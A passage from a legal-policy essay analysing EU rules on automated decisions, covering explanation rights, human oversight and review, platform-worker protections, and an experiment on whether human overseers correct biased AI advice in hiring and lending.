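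For the bank, this ruling makes Guiding Principle 6 largely binding where the app refuses individuals automatically. However, the GDPR requires an explanation only on request, whereas under Principle 6 reasons should accompany a serious decision. The small company that applies through the app has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Neither does an applicant whose case a clerk genuinely decided, unless the score itself counts as an automated decision.

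Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to help in the clerk's case. If a deployer bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, it gives the person affected a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and is outside the postponed part of the Act. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed part includes the rules on classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore make the formal argument that the right cannot apply until December 2027 because no system counts as high-risk before then, and a court would have to address it.

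The table matches the provisions that the paper cites under these three Principles with those in the adopted acts.

| Duty | Cited in the paper | Adopted provision | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Draft AI Act, Art. 52 | AI Act, Art. 50 | Notice for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes |
| Disclosure | None | AI Act, Art. 26(11) | Notice that a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about individuals |
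| Disclosure | GDPR, Arts. 13–15 | Unchanged | Notice of decisions under Art. 22 |
| Traceability | None | AI Act, Arts. 12 and 26(6) | Automatic logs, which deployers generally keep for at least six months |
| Reasons | Draft DSA, Art. 15 | DSA, Art. 17 | Specific reasons for removing or demoting content and for closing accounts |
| Reasons | Draft Platform Work Directive, Art. 8(1) | Platform Work Directive, Art. 11 | Written reasons for suspending accounts or refusing pay |
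| Reasons | GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Unchanged, but see C-203/22 | Explanation of how the system actually used the person's data |
| Reasons | None | AI Act, Art. 86 | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Systems that nobody can explain

Some systems may be too opaque for any of this, a problem the CJEU addressed six weeks after ELI published the Principles. Case C-817/19 concerned the EU directive on passenger name records, under which authorities automatically compare airline passengers' data with police databases and pre-determined criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals. Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, reports that five out of six people the systems flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It ruled that the word "pre-determined"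 excludes self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review. It added that opaque AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy.

The Court also required authorities to document the processing so that others can verify its lawfulness. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court. The court hearing the case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including how the programs work.

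Rotenberg, in *The Law of Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Fundamental Rights*, sees this judgment as support for Guiding Principles 5 and 6. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had written that the algorithms must function transparently and that their results must be traceable. Rotenberg points out that the ELI paper also distinguishes transparency from traceability, and concludes that the legal status of machine learning will remain unclear until traceability is established. The Court's concern about opacity matches the rule that complexity does not excuse an arbitrary decision.

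The parallel is convincing, but Rotenberg goes too far in calling the judgment a "red line for machine learning techniques". The Court excluded systems that change their own criteria unchecked, and it did so because of a word in one directive on mass surveillance. A model that learned from old loans, and that a bank tested and then stopped updating, does not obviously fall under this. Verfassungsblog (2023) likewise called the exact scope of the prohibition debatable. Rotenberg's best argument is the Court's remark about opacity, since a model that no longer changes can be just as hard to understand. Even so, when the Court ruled on credit scoring in 2025, it required an explanation of complex methods rather than banning them.

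Another objection is that an explanation of a complex model may be readable and still wrong about how the model decided. Explanation software often fits a simple model that approximates the complex one only for cases similar to the one being explained. The simple model might identify income as the main factor when the original relied on a combination of age and postcode. The Vienna case shows that an explanation can fail to match the decision in practice. The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman, including her score, suggested very good credit, while the profiling behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. But this is weak evidence about complex models, because the agency may have disclosed a different calculation from the one it had supplied to the phone operator.

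One reply is that loan officers also rationalise, and that the law has always accepted reasons that justify a decision, whatever the officer actually thought. Such reasons might be enough under Guiding Principle 6, but they are not enough under the GDPR, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" and held that the agency must explain any difference between the two results.

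A better reply is to give explanations that someone can test. If the bank tells an applicant that the app would have approved a loan of €10,000, an expert can check this by running the stored version of the model with only that figure changed. This works even if nobody understands how the model works inside, but only if the bank has kept the version and the data, so Guiding Principle 6 depends heavily on Guiding Principle 5. The bank could still pick a true but harmless example and leave out that a different postcode would also have changed the result. Applicants cannot detect this themselves, so a court or authority with access to the model has to test other changes too. If the system changes too often for such tests, the bank cannot show that its reasons are true and should not use the system to refuse loans.

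## Human oversight, human review and access to justice

An applicant who receives proper reasons from the bank may spot a mistake in them, such as an instalment listed as unpaid when it was paid off last year. The applicant then needs a person with the power to correct it, and Guiding Principle 10 provides for this human review. But many people never complain, so Guiding Principle 9 also requires operators to supervise the system on their own initiative.

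### Supervising the system

Guiding Principle 9 requires human oversight to be "reasonable and proportionate" to the risks and the rights at stake. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell illustrates this with a consulting firm and a business school. The firm's software screens CVs, rates candidates for junior posts and selects whom to hire. It adjusts its criteria to the performance of earlier recruits, so it may keep choosing people who resemble them. Candidates also have to enter their CVs in a standard form, and the software ignores any strength the form has no field for. The firm should therefore check regularly for biased choices and for effects on the diversity and quality of its staff. The business school's software assigns classrooms by class size, technical needs and timetable. Occasional checks are enough for this software, provided that someone can step in when it assigns two classes to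 the same room.

The commentary does not mention a further problem, which is that the firm learns how its recruits perform but not how the rejected candidates would have performed. The bank likewise sees which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Good repayment figures are therefore no evidence that the refusals are correct, and someone has to examine the refusals themselves.

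Under the commentary, operators decide the frequency and scope of oversight based on their own risk assessment, unless the law sets them. They do not have to approve each decision, which would defeat the purpose of automating. According to the commentary, operators can be expected to supervise properly because they are responsible for the system's decisions and the damage it causes. For a lender, this incentive is stronger for preventing bad loans than wrongful refusals, because a bad loan can cost the bank the whole sum, while a wrongful refusal costs it some interest and rarely leads to a lawsuit.

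The AI Act is more specific about who must do what. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on its output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must comply from December 2027. Even then, neither article specifies how many refusals it should check or how many errors are too many.

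### Reviewing one decision

The Guiding Principles illustrate human review with a ride platform that tracks its drivers through phones installed in their cars. If a driver completes fewer than five rides in a week, the platform immediately disables the account and treats this as grounds for dismissal. But the driver may have been on leave, or the phone may have lost its connection. Running the system again would produce the same result, because its data would still show too few rides. A person can check the leave records or the phone and reverse the dismissal.

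Real platforms have made similar mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, recount that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. They also cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These workers' own accounts from one US state do not measure how often European platforms err, but they do suggest that reviewing decisions can change many of them.

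EU lawmakers have since gone further than the paper. It cites the draft Platform Work Directive, which would have given workers a right to have an automated dismissal reviewed afterwards. Article 10(5) of the adopted directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. The ride platform could still use the five-ride rule to flag drivers, but a person would have to decide before any driver lost their account. Article 11 adds a right to an explanation, a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision, and a review with a written reply within two weeks.

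Article 10 also requires platforms to oversee their systems and to evaluate, at least every two years, how the systems' decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part. Platforms must have enough trained staff with the authority to override the system, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. If an evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. These rules protect self-employed drivers as well as employees.

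Stawiska (2026) reported on the news site EUobserver, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) adds in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft law.

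Drivers in the other countries generally cannot invoke the directive against a private platform until national law implements it, but they can already rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, as a case against Uber shows. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, summarised the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. After complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026. Uber has stopped the practice but appealed.

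The dates support one of the paper's arguments for internal review. A system can cut off a driver's income within seconds, but the fine came four years after the period in question ended.

Where no law requires a review, however, the operator sets the terms. Guiding Principle 10 covers "selected significant decisions", and the operator chooses which ones. An individual refused by the bank's app can demand human intervention under the GDPR, but a small company gets only what the bank offers. The bank could give the company two days to object, or hand the case to a clerk who sees only the score, and still claim to offer human review. A useful review needs a person who can see the data, accept new evidence and reverse the refusal.

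### The errors that nobody reports

Even a generous review procedure leaves most errors uncorrected if few people use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's app refuses 4,000 requests in a year and 5% of the refusals, or 200, are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants asks for a review and succeeds, the bank corrects 20 errors and 180 remain. The people who ask are also unlikely to be typical, because someone used to dealing with banks will probably object more readily than someone who assumes the computer is right.

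A small random check would probably reveal that something is wrong. If an employee examines 60 of the refusals, the chance that all 60 are correct is 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5%, so the chance of finding at least one error is about 95%. This assumes that the employee recognises every error. An employee who misses half of them has only a 78% chance of finding any. Rarer errors also need larger samples. If only 1% of the refusals were wrong, the bank would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

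Finding one error can help the bank find others, but does not correct them. If the employee discovers that the credit bureau still reports loans that applicants have paid off, the bank can search its logs for every refusal that depended on such a loan. The 180 applicants then get a new decision without having complained. To find bias, the employee also has to look at accepted requests, just as the tax authority needs the records of taxpayers who have not complained.

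### A way to reach a person

People exercise a right when they ask for a review, and a badly designed app can prevent them from asking. Guiding Principle 8 therefore calls for a human alternative. In one illustration, customers can contact an insurer only through its app. A customer whose risk has fallen wants to report this and pay a lower premium, but the form lists only a few types of change and omits the one the customer needs, so the customer keeps paying too much.

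The bank can avoid this by providing a telephone number or a branch where staff can change the data. A hotline whose staff can only fill in the same form would not help an applicant whose income doesn't fit the form's fields.

The Principle matters most when a decision has irreversible effects. In another example, a platform for digital art removes content that its system classifies as illegal or contrary to its rules. If the system counts more than two violations in a week, it closes the creator's account and deletes all their work, including pieces that nobody objected to. The creator then cannot use the complaint procedure, which requires an account. A court might later award compensation, but it cannot restore a deleted drawing if no copy exists. According to the commentary, people should therefore be able to challenge such a decision before the system carries it out.

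The DSA solves part of this problem. Article 20 requires platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after they remove content or close an account. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from making them solely by automated means. The art platform could not deny the creator access to this procedure. But the original removal can still be fully automated, and a complaint does not suspend it. If the platform had already erased the files, a successful complaint would restore the account without them.

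Guiding Principle 8 adds the missing delay before content is erased. The platform can hide illegal content at once and erase it only when the time for complaints has run out. This protects the public just as well as immediate erasure and costs little more than storage.

### Whether overseers catch bias

All these safeguards depend on people noticing when a system is wrong. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in hiring and lending, with discouraging results. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes as a test of work performance. They also received a small loan, tripled it by investing it, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models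 to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a fair AI and 477 received advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen. The researchers told the users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

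The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals who decided without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. A biased system can evidently influence the overall result even when people often disregard its advice.

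Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' own preferences influenced their choices just as much without an AI as with the fair AI. This supports a more modest reading than their conclusion that participants overrode the fair AI to suit those preferences. The professionals added their own biases to the decisions and did not filter out the AI's biases.

The experiment's findings apply most to a clerk who decides case by case with a recommendation on the screen, and less to other kinds of supervision. Participants were not asked to look for bias across hundreds of results, as an auditor would. They also saw the same information about each applicant as the AI used, so they could not add a missing fact like the one that saves the driver in the paper's illustration. The Berlin research institute HIIG argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.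 The experiment does not refute this, but most participants who claimed this about their own judgement would have earned more by following the AI.

Critics of human oversight can use these results to make a more serious objection, that oversight only shifts the blame. A clerk with two minutes per file and no access to the underlying data will usually confirm the refusal. If the refusal turns out to be discriminatory, the bank can blame the clerk, and it may also argue that Article 22 did not apply because a human decided. The applicant would then be worse off than with an openly automated refusal.

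The usual reply is that training, authority and time change the result. This is plausible but unproven, because the experiment did not compare trained with untrained overseers, or hurried with unhurried ones. Follow-up interviews and workshops with thirteen of the professionals give it some support. Participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and lacked feedback on whether decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends training, guidelines and continuous monitoring of results.

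Authority is probably the hardest of the three to provide. In the lending scenario, the generic model predicted repayment more accurately than the fair one (92% against 85%), so a bank that judges its staff only by loan losses would discourage them from overriding a discriminatory system. The Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal, but the AI Act does not give the bank's staff this protection. Under the Principles, the bank remains responsible to the applicant whatever its staff did.

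The bank can test its overseers by adding some refusals it knows to be wrong to the files they check and counting how many they find. If they find few, it should give them more time or better information, and should not count their signatures as a safeguard in the meantime.

### Harm from a system that works as intended

A system can cause harm even if overseers find no errors in it. Under Guiding Principle 11, operators should consider how their systems affect society, including democratic values, fundamental rights and social cohesion. In the principle's illustration, a delivery platform compares each driver's delivery time with the average of all drivers in the previous week. Drivers who do not beat that average by at least 2% lose 30% of their pay. Accidents rise sharply as drivers hurry to avoid the cut.

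The formula requires a small improvement each week, and these improvements compound. If a delivery takes 30 minutes on average and the drivers just meet the target every week, the average falls by 2% a week, and after 26 weeks the same delivery must take 30 × 0.98<sup>26</sup>, or about 17.7 minutes. Eventually, the streets and traffic lights make further improvement impossible. From then on, a driver who exactly matches last week's average loses 30%, although nobody has become slower. Reviewing individual pay slips would not uncover the problem, because each one is correct under the formula.

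This example shows little of what the Principle adds to the law because, as the commentary notes, the draft Platform Work Directive already prohibited systems that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. That prohibition, now in Article 12, protects only people with an employment relationship, so the Principle still adds protection for genuinely self-employed couriers. Simet and Bacciarelli report similar pressure on drivers in a dozen countries, who accepted unsafe rides because refusing them could lower their ratings.

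The Principle could matter for the bank if the app refused most businesses in one poor district. Each refusal might be lawful and correct on the figures, but together they could leave the district short of credit and make the next applicants there look even riskier. Under Guiding Principle 11, the bank should notice this and reduce the harm, for instance by having staff review borderline requests from the district.

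The Principle would be very hard to enforce against the bank because it says that operators "should acknowledge" potential effects, without specifying who could demand a remedy or how much harm is too much. Its aims can also conflict, since lending more in the district might mean more defaults and higher interest for everyone else. Legislators have made parts of the idea enforceable by prescribing a procedure. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to society. Article 27 of the AI Act will require lenders to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system to judge individuals' creditworthiness. Neither requirement applies to the bank's business loans, so the bank decides whether anyone examines their effect on the district.
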